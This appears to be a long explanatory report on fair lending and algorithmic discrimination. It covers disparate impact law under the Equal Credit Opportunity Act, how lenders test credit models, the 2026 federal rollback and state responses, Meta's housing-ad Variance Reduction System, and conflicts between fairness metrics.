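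In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims, with limits, under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which opposes broad disparate impact rules, lists three of the limits: the complainant must prove that a specific policy caused the disparity, the business must get a fair chance to defend the policy, and any remedy must be race-neutral. The Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allows such claims.

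### Measuring the disparity

Suppose 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people apply for a loan, and the lender's model approves 700 of the white applicants and 500 of the Black applicants. The adverse impact ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. Here it is 50% / 70%, or about 71%, which is below the 80% threshold of the four-fifths rule.

If each group had only ten applicants and the model approved seven from one and five from the other, the ratio would be the same, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Lenders therefore check whether a disparity is statistically significant as well as how large it is.

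The ratio is also uninformative when a lender approves almost everyone. If a lender approves 98% of white applicants and 94% of Black applicants, the ratio is 96%, which is close to parity, although the lender refuses Black applicants three times as often. For credit scores, lenders can use the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the averages are 670 and 640 and the standard deviation is 60, the standardised mean difference is 0.5.

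### Two models with almost the same accuracy

Now suppose the lender in the first example builds a second model:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 700 of 1,000 | 660 of 1,000 |
| Black applicants approved | 500 of 1,000 | 540 of 1,000 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 71% | 82% |
| Loans made | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Defaults | 96 | 99 |
| Default rate | 8.0% | 8.25% |

The lender can justify Model 1 on the grounds that it predicts repayment. But Model 2 predicts repayment almost as well with a much smaller disparity, so Model 1 could fail at the alternative step.

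Both models approve the same 1,100 people but select different borrowers for the last 100 loans. Model 1 selects people with long credit histories, of whom 80 are white, 20 are Black and 10 will default. Model 2 selects people with short credit histories who have always paid their rent on time, of whom 40 are white, 60 are Black and 13 will default. The two groups have similar default rates but different racial mixes.

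Whether Model 2 is good enough depends on how the lender measures performance. Suppose each repaid loan earns $1,000 and each default loses $5,000. The lender then makes a profit of $624,000 with Model 1 and $606,000 with Model 2, which is 2.9% less. The share of loans repaid falls from 92% to 91.75%, a relative drop of only 0.3%. A lender willing to give up 2% of performance would therefore accept Model 2 if it measured repayment but reject it if it measured profit.

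### Why there are many such models

Many different models can predict default with similar accuracy, which researchers call "model multiplicity". Developers have to choose which past loans to train on, which features to include and how complex the model may be, and many of these choices barely affect overall accuracy. With 40 optional features, developers can choose from more than a trillion combinations, and because the features overlap, many combinations work about equally well. Overall accuracy counts a model's mistakes regardless of who they affect, so equally accurate models can treat groups quite differently.

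However, a much less discriminatory model may not exist. If two groups differ considerably in how often they repay, every accurate model may approve them at different rates. A search can also find an improvement that isn't real. If a lender tries 5,000 models on one sample of applicants and picks the one with the smallest disparity, part of that model's advantage is probably luck, so the lender has to check it on new applicants.

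### What lenders do

Lenders rarely publish their tests, so Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations for *The Fair Lending Model*. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the fair lending laws described a unit responsible for compliance. Staff first sort models by risk and give the most scrutiny to those that directly affect customers.

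Reviewers next check the inputs for protected attributes and obvious proxies, and ask whether each feature has a sensible connection to creditworthiness. A former regulator said lenders often keep colour-coded lists of variables, banning red ones, investigating yellow ones and accepting green ones. Some lenders also test whether a feature correlates strongly with a protected attribute.

After reviewing the variables in a model that approves or prices loans, lenders check its outcomes with measures such as the adverse impact ratio. The variable review can remove an obvious proxy, and the outcome check can reveal a disparity that the remaining features produce together.

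If the disparity is too large, many lenders look for an alternative model. Most of those interviewed described a method called "drop-one", in which the lender removes one feature, retrains the model, and sees how accuracy and the disparity change. It then puts the feature back and tries the next. With 40 features, this produces only 40 alternatives. The remaining features can often make up for the missing one, as the earlier sections showed. One engineer said the method no longer works.

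A few lenders search much more widely. They build thousands of models with different features and settings, and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best. These lenders may use data on race to compare the finished models, but not as an input to any of them.

### How the input rule gets in the way

Many lenders fear a claim of disparate treatment, so they keep protected data away from the people who build their models and have a separate team test the models. One engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model did badly in testing, its builders would hear only that they had to change it. They weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change.

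As a partial solution, one lender gives its developers a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can run it, because someone who tried 150 versions might be able to infer the demographic information.

The same fear keeps many lenders from adopting newer methods that use group membership during training. The researchers think lenders overestimate this legal risk, but the fear still leads firms to choose methods that many of their own staff consider inadequate.

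### Wide variation

There is no standard test. One lender compares the default rates its model predicts for each group with the group's past default rates, and considers the model low-risk if it doesn't make the gap worse. This approach accepts any disparity that matches past differences in repayment. Another lender often skips statistical testing for models that use ordinary credit data, because its staff don't know what they would change in response to the results. Firms mostly test only for race and sex, although the law also protects other characteristics.

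Lenders also disagree about how much performance to give up for a smaller disparity. Some accept no loss. One vendor said that modellers would treat a change of 0.000001 in the AUC as meaningful. Another pointed out that lenders may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before they retrain it, and asked why a similar loss was unacceptable if it reduced discrimination.

Executives usually make the final decision. They can reject a fairer model because of its cost and accept the legal risk of keeping the original. The compliance team may then write a memo justifying the disparity to regulators. Several people said that searches for alternatives could become exercises in producing these memos.

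Clearer guidance might reduce this variation. After the CFPB published a paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses, many lenders adopted the method. Several interviewees also wanted an official figure for how much performance a lender should be willing to lose. But others said the lack of precise rules had given them room to try better methods.

### Examiners mattered more than lawsuits

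US bank regulators can examine a lender even if nobody has complained, whereas the agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. Black and colleagues found that these examinations, known as supervision, drove lenders' compliance work more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one lender said its search for alternatives was "really probably more to avoid an unpleasant fair lending exam" than to reduce the risk of litigation.

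A rejected applicant sees only one decision, while an examiner can ask for thousands. The requirement to test also seems to matter, since one vendor said that insurers did not regularly test for bias and would not unless they had to.

The study is good evidence of what large lenders do and why, but it doesn't measure whether their work reduced disparities. The researchers didn't interview anyone from smaller lenders or state regulators, and the people they interviewed may have described their own work too favourably.

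A system that depends on supervision can also weaken quickly, because a new administration can change what examiners look for without changing the law. Before the CFPB amended Regulation B, it announced in a memo that it would stop bias supervision and enforcement based only on statistical evidence.

### The federal withdrawal

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB proposed removing the effects test that November. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. On 22 April 2026 it adopted the change as proposed, and the rule took effect on 21 July.

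On 7 August the FTC, which also enforces the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, said it would no longer bring disparate impact claims either. Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims* reports that the agency also loosened or otherwise changed the terms of three settlements from the Biden administration. The FTC will still bring disparate treatment claims under the Act.

Under the new rule, a proxy is illegal only if the lender intends it. It is still illegal for a car lender to add postcode to its model because its managers want fewer Black customers. But if a learning algorithm gives postcode the same weight because it reduces prediction errors, and nobody intends a racial effect, the rule doesn't forbid it. The rule therefore doesn't cover the unintentional proxies that machine learning is especially likely to produce.

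Commenters told the CFPB that intent would be particularly hard to prove with AI models. The agency replied that disparate impact liability could burden AI developers and make it harder to use such models to expand access to credit. Some lenders asked the agency to confirm that they could keep estimating customers' race to test their own models. It declined to add this to the regulation, saying the guidance would have to be too detailed.

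### Does the Act cover effects?

The Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The CFPB argues that this wording does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. It points out that the Act has no phrase like those in two laws under which the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact claims. Employment law covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker because of race, and the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home.

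The best reply is that the Supreme Court, in *Inclusive Communities*, said two sections of the Fair Housing Act allow disparate impact claims, though only one contains the phrase about making homes unavailable. That phrase is in the section on selling and renting homes, not the section on home loans. If a plain ban on discrimination in home loans covers effects, one on discrimination in credit could too.

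The CFPB answers that the section on home loans includes an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if the law covered only disparate treatment. It says the exemptions in the credit law differ because they permit what would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as certain uses of age.

Opponents also point out that courts setting punitive damages under the Act must consider how intentional a violation was, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that intentional conduct comes in degrees. It gives little weight to the 1976 committee reports because Congress votes on a law's text, not on the reports about it.

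Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate impact claims under the Act, though the Supreme Court later vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed, without deciding, that such claims are possible. The CFPB says that none of these courts closely analysed the wording.

The argument from the wording is serious, but the section on home loans poses a real difficulty for it. The CFPB acknowledges that the Supreme Court explained little of its reading of that section, so the agency has to supply much of the reasoning. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) predicts that the question will reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority may well agree with the CFPB.

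The CFPB also argues that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to balance results by race, which may be unconstitutional. Some commenters replied that, unlike university admissions, lending does not involve competition for a limited number of places. In the two-model example, 40 fewer white applicants get loans under Model 2 because the lender makes exactly 1,200 loans either way. A lender with enough money could approve more people.

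### The lawsuits against the rule

The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first lawsuit against the rule on 27 May 2026, in Washington, D.C. Two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, sell fair lending analysis or software. SolasAI says that clients have paused work with it because of the rule (Jensen, 2026, *Housing Groups Sue To Block CFPB's ECOA Overhaul*). This is some evidence that lenders are cutting back on testing, although SolasAI has a financial interest in the case. The plaintiffs also argue that the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, had no authority to issue the rule.

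They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case. Both sides have until 12 January 2027 to finish submitting written arguments, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The rule applies to lenders until a court sets it aside. The Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid.

According to Rouzer, the October lawsuit, filed in federal court in Massachusetts, also challenges two other parts of the rule. One narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The other restricts special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders design loans for groups that would otherwise struggle to get credit.

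### States that still look at effects

In September 2026, the attorneys general of 14 states, including California, New York and Illinois, issued joint guidance on discrimination law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* says that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress or change state protections. The guidance creates no new duties, but in it the attorneys general warn lenders that a practice federal agencies now ignore may still be illegal. A lender that operates nationally therefore still has reasons to test its models, as does any mortgage lender covered by the Fair Housing Act.

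Massachusetts had already acted against a lender over its algorithms. In July 2025 Earnest, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to test its models for disparate impact. One model used the average default rate of former students at an applicant's college, which allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. A careful borrower could get worse terms because other people from the same college had defaulted. The state also objected to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The case therefore involved both the information the lender considered and the results it produced.

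New Jersey went further by writing disparate impact into detailed state rules, which it adopted on 15 December 2025 (Jaworski and Bernstein, 2026). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the rules use a two-step version of the test for housing and mortgage claims and make clear that non-profit advocacy groups may file complaints. A group can collect evidence from many applicants, which partly overcomes the problem that each applicant sees only one decision.

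The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to stop the New Jersey rules, which its lawyers call "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*). The Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents the association, argues that the rules violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and conflict with federal civil rights law. It also says they drop the limits the Supreme Court set in *Inclusive Communities*, and that a business can reliably comply only by sorting its customers by race.

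The interviews with lenders suggest that this last claim is exaggerated. A lender can build many models that don't use race, compare their results, and choose one partly because of its effects on racial groups. Two applicants with the same file then get the same decision whatever their race, but courts may have to decide whether choosing the model this way is itself a form of racial discrimination.

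## What happened when Facebook's advertising system faced first one kind of rule and then the other?

Lenders face input rules and outcome rules at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. Facebook's housing ads in the United States faced them roughly one after the other. In 2019 the company, now called Meta, agreed to limit the information advertisers could use to choose an audience. In 2022 it agreed to limit how much the people who saw an ad could differ from that audience.

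### Two decisions about who sees an ad

Suppose a landlord wants to advertise a flat on Facebook. In the first step, called targeting, the landlord chooses an audience, such as everyone who lives within 25 miles. The budget usually pays to reach only part of that audience, so in the second step, called delivery, Facebook decides which of those people see the ad.

Facebook makes the second decision by auction. Each time it has a space to fill on someone's screen, it compares the ads aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's score:

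Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Facebook choose each bid.

Suppose the landlord bids $10 and the ad's quality score is 0.05. Facebook predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click and a 1% chance that a certain woman will. The ad then scores 0.25 for him and 0.15 for her. If the best rival ad scores 0.20 for both, Facebook shows the landlord's ad only to him, although the landlord targeted both of them. The same thing can happen when Facebook predicts equal interest, because if other advertisers bid more for women, the landlord's ad will go mostly to men.

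Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues showed in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) that market effects and Facebook's predictions of relevance both skewed ad delivery. They ran paired ads with the same audience and targeting, so that differences in who saw them came from the platform. An ad's content and its budget each contributed significantly to the skew, even when the targeting was highly inclusive.

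Facebook does not tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad. Auditors get around this by uploading lists of people whose race they know from public voter records, arranged so that a viewer's location reveals their race.

### The 2019 limits on targeting

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a civil rights group, and other plaintiffs settled a lawsuit against Facebook on 29 March 2019. A day earlier, the US housing department had charged the company with discrimination in both ad targeting and ad delivery. The settlement dealt with targeting.

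Facebook stopped letting advertisers of housing, jobs and credit target people by age, gender, postcode or "multicultural affinity", according to Search Engine Journal's *Facebook Makes Changes to Housing, Employment, and Credit Ads*. Facebook also removed other options that described protected groups or seemed related to them. From December 2019 it published active housing ads in a searchable library, so people could look for ads they had not been shown.

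These input rules removed the direct way of excluding people, but they did less about advertisers who already had a list of names. Imana and colleagues later uploaded such lists for ads they had declared as housing ads. Their lists were balanced by race and sex, but a landlord's list of past tenants may be mostly white.

The settlement also changed a tool called Lookalike Audience. An advertiser gave Facebook a source list, such as its current customers, and an algorithm found other users who resembled the people on it. For housing, job and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audience, which also found similar users but did not use protected attributes.

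Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared Facebook's Lookalike and Special Ad audience tools. They gave both tools a source list of 10,000 Black people, then checked how many people from two much larger lists, one of Black people and one of white people, each resulting audience included. The Lookalike audience contained 61% of the large Black list and only 16% of the white one. The Special Ad audience had a similar skew, perhaps slightly smaller. The skew persisted when the researchers repeated the test with other randomly chosen source lists.

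The researchers called the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because their large lists covered only North Carolina and most of each audience probably lived elsewhere. But the result is not surprising. Training pushes a lending model that isn't shown race to infer it only if race helps predict repayment, whereas a tool that looks for people similar to those on a source list doesn't need that link. If the list is mostly Black, any interest or habit that is more common among Black users counts as a similarity, so the tool will favour Black users without knowing anyone's race.

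### The 2022 agreement on delivery

The US Justice Department sued Meta on 21 June 2022 and filed a settlement the same day. The court approved the settlement on 27 June. The department challenged the targeting options, the similarity tool and the delivery algorithm, which it said relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. It alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum.

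Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta kept the 2019 limits on targeting and stopped offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads. For delivery, the agreement required Meta to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) that would make the audience that saw each housing ad more like the audience eligible to see it, rather than taking the same approach as for targeting and removing race and sex from the algorithm. The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on numerical targets by the end of the year.

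The VRS works as follows:

1. Meta estimates the make-up of the eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's targeting and saw at least one ad of any kind in the past 30 days. People who saw more ads count for more.
2. Once the housing ad is running, Meta measures each group's share of its impressions. One impression is one display of the ad.
3. It adds up the differences between the two sets of shares and halves the total. The result is the variance.
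4. It raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to reduce the variance, then measures again.

Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race, with four racial groups. If the eligible audience is 60% white, 20% Black, 12% Hispanic and 8% other, and the ad's impressions are 70%, 12%, 10% and 8%, the differences are 10, 8, 2 and 0 points. The variance is half their sum, or 10%, which is the share of impressions that would have to move between groups to match the eligible audience.

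In the earlier auction, raising the bid for the woman from $10 to $16 would lift the ad's score from 0.15 to 0.21. That would beat the rival ad, so she would see the ad for the flat.

### Measuring race without recording it

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from surname and postcode. The estimates are sometimes wrong. Meta uses them only to produce totals for groups of users, and adds random noise to those totals so that nobody can work out any one person's estimated race. Guidehouse, the consultancy that checked Meta's compliance, says in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) that Meta does not keep anyone's race, reported or estimated, in its user database.

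The part of the VRS that adjusts the bids doesn't receive the user's race or sex either. It receives the latest measurement of variance and a numerical summary of the user, and predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the variance. This can work only if the summary contains information correlated with race and sex. The VRS therefore depends on the same kind of inference that let Special Ad Audience reproduce the racial makeup of a source list, but uses it to reduce the variance.

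### Targets and results

The two sides agreed on targets that rose in three stages during 2023, which the Justice Department (2023) set out in a letter to the court. Each target is a share of housing ads whose variance must be no more than 10% or 5%. These are the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

| Variance | Target, April 2023 | First result | Target, December 2023 | Result, May to August 2024 |
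|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse confirmed that Meta met every target, as it had in its four earlier reports. It recalculated the results from Meta's totals for each ad and got exactly the same figures. It also tested the method on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how certain an estimate of race had to be before Meta used it, but it considered Meta's 50% threshold reasonable.

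Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse could not inspect Meta's internal data or run its own ads, so it had little way to tell whether the totals were right. It also received no information about what advertisers paid.

### What the smaller gaps cost

To fill these gaps, Imana and colleagues ran each of their own ads twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches on the VRS, and once undeclared. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, so they advertised a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20, with an audience of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex.

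Without the VRS, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less correction because it was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the VRS.

Ads with the VRS also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12%. These figures largely measure the same loss, because the budgets were fixed. The researchers also examined the hair product ad, which Facebook tended to show to Black women when the VRS was off. In four of six pairs, switching the VRS on reduced the number of people reached in both of the groups compared. This is called levelling down, because the gap closes without anyone in the disadvantaged group gaining.

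The baseline in this experiment is somewhat circular. The researchers could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the ads with the VRS on, and those ads were bound to look fairly close to the baseline. But the change is visible without the baseline. The hair product ad's audience was 60% to 65% Black with the VRS off and 43% to 44% Black with it on.

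Balance may be possible without the loss of reach. In another 36 comparisons, the researchers split the $20 equally between four separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. This usually reached more people in every group than one campaign with the VRS. However, it requires sorting individuals by race before showing them an ad, which Meta designed the VRS to avoid. The researchers suggest Meta could do the sorting itself, using its estimates.

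Meta also voluntarily extended the VRS to job and credit ads, but without binding targets. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, its audience was still 55% to 60% Black. Job and credit ads face the same kind of targeting limits as housing ads, so those limits probably don't explain the much larger change for housing. This test used only one ad with three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered more than the VRS itself.

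### What an ad could do and still pass

The targets are based on impressions, not the number of people who see an ad. In an example from Imana and colleagues, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has zero variance by sex.

The targets also count every ad equally, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using data on about 33,000 political ads. If Meta left the largest 19% of ads uncorrected, as the 10% target for race would allow, 79% of impressions would go uncorrected, though the researchers don't show that Meta did this.

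A limit of 10% is also loose for a small group. If 12% of the eligible audience is Black but 4% of the impressions go to Black users, the variance is 8% and the ad passes. Relative to their numbers, Black users see the ad less than a third as often as everyone else. A lender with an adverse impact ratio that low would be far below the four-fifths threshold.

Ebadolahi (2025) notes in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that the VRS covers only race and gender, and does not address discrimination based on the two combined. Suppose an audience contains equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and Facebook shows an ad only to Black men and white women. Half the viewers are Black and half are women, as in the audience, so both variances are zero, but no Black woman sees the ad.

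Finally, the VRS takes the advertiser's audience as given. If a landlord uploads a list that is 90% white, the VRS adjusts delivery toward an audience that is about 90% white. Only a rule on targeting can deal with that, so the 2019 limits were still needed alongside the outcome rule.

### Comparing the two stages

The case supports two fairly narrow conclusions. Removing protected attributes from a tool that searches for similar people did not make its audiences racially neutral. Setting a numerical limit on results and measuring them regularly made the delivery of housing ads more balanced but reduced their reach.

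The Facebook case does not allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of rule. The 2019 evidence comes from an audience tool, while the later evidence comes from ad delivery, which the 2019 settlement did not cover. Nobody tested whether removing race and sex from the delivery algorithm would have worked. The 2022 settlement also kept the input rules, so the second stage combined both approaches.

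Meta is an unusual company to generalise from because it can estimate race for a national population and correct an ad's delivery while the ad is still running. A lender that adjusted its standards during the day to balance that morning's approvals would treat identical applicants differently. Meta also negotiated the targets itself and faced a federal lawsuit if the talks failed. None of these studies measured whether anyone failed to find a home, which is the harm that housing law is meant to prevent.

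### After June 2026

The agreed term of court oversight ran until 27 June 2026. Meta had to operate the VRS only during that term, and it is unclear whether the company has kept the system running since. The Justice Department's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five compliance reports covering the period up to August 2024. It has no results for the final 22 months of the term.

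Outsiders can check the input rules more easily, because any advertiser can see which options are missing but not whether the VRS has changed a bid. For housing, job and financial ads, Meta still generally fixes the age range at 18 to 65 and over, includes all genders and sets a minimum radius around a location, according to a June 2026 version of its *Ads and Commerce* documentation.

NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) says the federal justice and housing departments refused to share their data on housing discrimination complaints, for the first time since the group began its annual reports in 1996.

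The settlement never applied outside the United States. In the Netherlands, the national human rights institute found that Meta discriminated by sex in showing job ads, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, Anadolu Ajansı's October 2026 interview with Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the women's rights organisation that pursued the case. The case began with an experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness paid Facebook to show real vacancies with gender-neutral wording and pictures.

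## Which outcome should count, and how can it be measured?

The outcome rules described so far measure different things. The four-fifths rule compares approval rates, the audit of the online lender compared profits, and Meta's targets compared an ad's viewers with its eligible audience. The same lending decisions can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Four ways to judge the same loans

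Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan. The lender's model rates each applicant low-risk or high-risk, and the lender approves only the low-risk ones. The table includes whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which a real lender never finds out.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 60 |
| Would default | 20 | 40 |
| Low-risk, approved | 80 (8 default) | 40 (4 default) |
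| High-risk, refused | 20 (12 would default) | 60 (36 would default) |

The lender fails two common measures of fairness and passes two others:

- Equal approval rates: the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, so it fails.
- Equal error rates: among people who would repay, it refuses 10% of group A (8 of 80) and 40% of group B (24 of 60). Among people who would default, it approves 40% of group A and 10% of group B. It fails on both kinds of error.
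- Calibration within groups: in both groups, 10% of low-risk applicants and 60% of high-risk applicants default. A rating means the same thing whoever gets it, so the lender passes.
- Equal profit per loan: if a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default loses $5,000, as in the earlier example, the lender makes $400 per loan in each group and passes.

A reliable member of group B can complain that they were four times as likely to be refused as a reliable member of group A. The lender can answer that it refused everyone with a 60% risk, regardless of group.

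The lender could equalise the approval rates at 60% without making more loans, by refusing 20 low-risk people in group A and approving 20 high-risk people in group B. Defaults would then rise from 12 to 22, and at the same prices the lender would lose an average of $600 per loan to group B. Twelve of the 20 new borrowers would also have a default on their record.

But calibration alone protects people very little. If the lender ignored everyone's file and gave all of group A a risk of 20% and all of group B a risk of 40%, both figures would be accurate as group averages. With a cut-off of 30%, it would refuse every member of group B.

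### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that Black and white defendants with a high-risk rating reoffended at similar rates, which was also true.

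Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the two with an equation. Applied to lending, it is:

Share of good payers rated high-risk = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

Here p is the share of the group that would default, v is the share of people rated high-risk who would default, and m is the share of defaulters whom the model wrongly rates low-risk. In the loan example, v is 60% for both groups. The equation gives 0.25 × 0.67 × 0.6 = 10% for group A and 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.9 = 40% for group B. If v and m are the same in both groups but p is not, the left-hand side of the equation has to differ between the groups.

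In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. Suppose that, in each group, 60% of the people a tool rates high-risk reoffend, and the tool misses 35% of reoffenders. The tool must then give a high-risk rating to 45% of the Black defendants who don't reoffend, compared with 28% of the white defendants who don't.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores with any number of levels. Its conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and that people who would default also have the same average score in both groups.

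The conflict follows from a short calculation. If a score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its default rate, p. Let x be the average score of its good payers and y the average score of its defaulters. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

In the loan example this is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25 for group A and 0.30/0.45 = 0.67 for group B. If x and y were the same for both groups, the left-hand side would be the same too, but the right-hand side differs. All three conditions can therefore hold only if the groups have equal default rates, or if the model predicts perfectly, so that x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when one of these exceptions nearly holds. The result applies equally to human judgement and software.

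The proof doesn't establish which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. Chouldechova points out that the consequences of a rating matter. If a high-risk rating leads to a longer sentence, unequal error rates mean that one group's non-reoffenders are punished more, but some courts and agencies use such ratings to offer help.

The proof also takes the recorded outcomes as given. Reoffending data usually count new arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the recorded difference between the groups is too large, and a tool perfectly calibrated to arrests will reproduce the error.

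### An uncontroversial price that fails three tests

An earlier section described an insurance example from Lindholm and colleagues in which expected claims depend on one permitted feature, and the protected characteristic adds nothing to the prediction. Charging each customer their expected claims seems fair by almost any insurer's standard. Yet this price fails all three of the most popular group measures:

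- Statistical parity requires prices to be unrelated to the protected characteristic. The feature that sets the price has a correlation of 0.1 with it.
- Equalised odds requires prices to be unrelated to the characteristic among customers with the same actual claims. The same correlation causes this failure.
- Predictive parity, in the strict form used here, requires claims to be unrelated to the characteristic among customers who pay the same price. Their average claims do match, but a second feature, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the characteristic, affects how widely claims vary around that average.

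The last failure matters less than the others, because the price would pass the simpler calibration check used for the lender above. Statistical parity creates a more practical problem. The first feature might be unrelated to the protected characteristic among another insurer's customers. That insurer could use the feature, while the first insurer could not, even though the feature predicts claims equally well for both. Lindholm and colleagues argue that such a rule would distort the market and conflict with the European Commission's guidelines, which allow true risk factors.

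### Default rates among approved borrowers

A regulator might try to avoid these conflicts by checking whether a lender's approved borrowers default equally often in each group. A higher default rate in one group can misleadingly suggest that the lender was more lenient towards it. Economists call this problem inframarginality, and Coots and colleagues explain why it arises.

Suppose a lender judges risk perfectly and approves everyone with a risk below 10%. In group A, 80 of the people it approves have a 2% risk and 20 have a 7% risk, so 3% default on average. In group B, 50 have a 5% risk and 50 have a 9% risk, so 7% default. The lender applied the same standard to everyone, but it appears to have favoured group B.

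Now suppose it secretly lowers the limit for group B to 6%. It refuses the 50 people with a 9% risk, and the default rate among its remaining group B borrowers falls to 5%. That is still above group A's 3%, so the lender appears to favour the group it is discriminating against. This happens because the default rate is an average over everyone below the cut-off, while the discrimination affects only people close to it.

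Comparing profits, as the audit did, can avoid this problem, but only if riskier borrowers pay higher interest rates. If everyone paid the same rate, average profits would be misleading in the same way as average default rates.

### Estimating race from a name and address

All these measures require knowing who belongs to which group. American lenders and regulators often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) to estimate an applicant's race from census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. For each race, it multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who are of that race by the share of that race's whole population who live in the applicant's area. It then rescales the results so they add up to 100%.

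Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black, and the applicant's area is home to four times as large a share of the Black population as of the white population. Multiplying the surname and location figures gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for Black, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6 / 2.2, or about 73%. The method assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each race, which isn't quite true because relatives often live near each other.

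Many Black and white Americans share surnames, a legacy of slavery, so the method often confuses the two groups. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) tested a version that also uses first names on 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose race was on record. It labelled 81% of them correctly but labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

Such mistakes usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, for an adverse impact ratio of 71%. If a quarter of the people labelled Black are really white, and a tenth of those labelled white are really Black, the measured approval rates are 68% and 55%. The measured ratio is then 81%, so the lender appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

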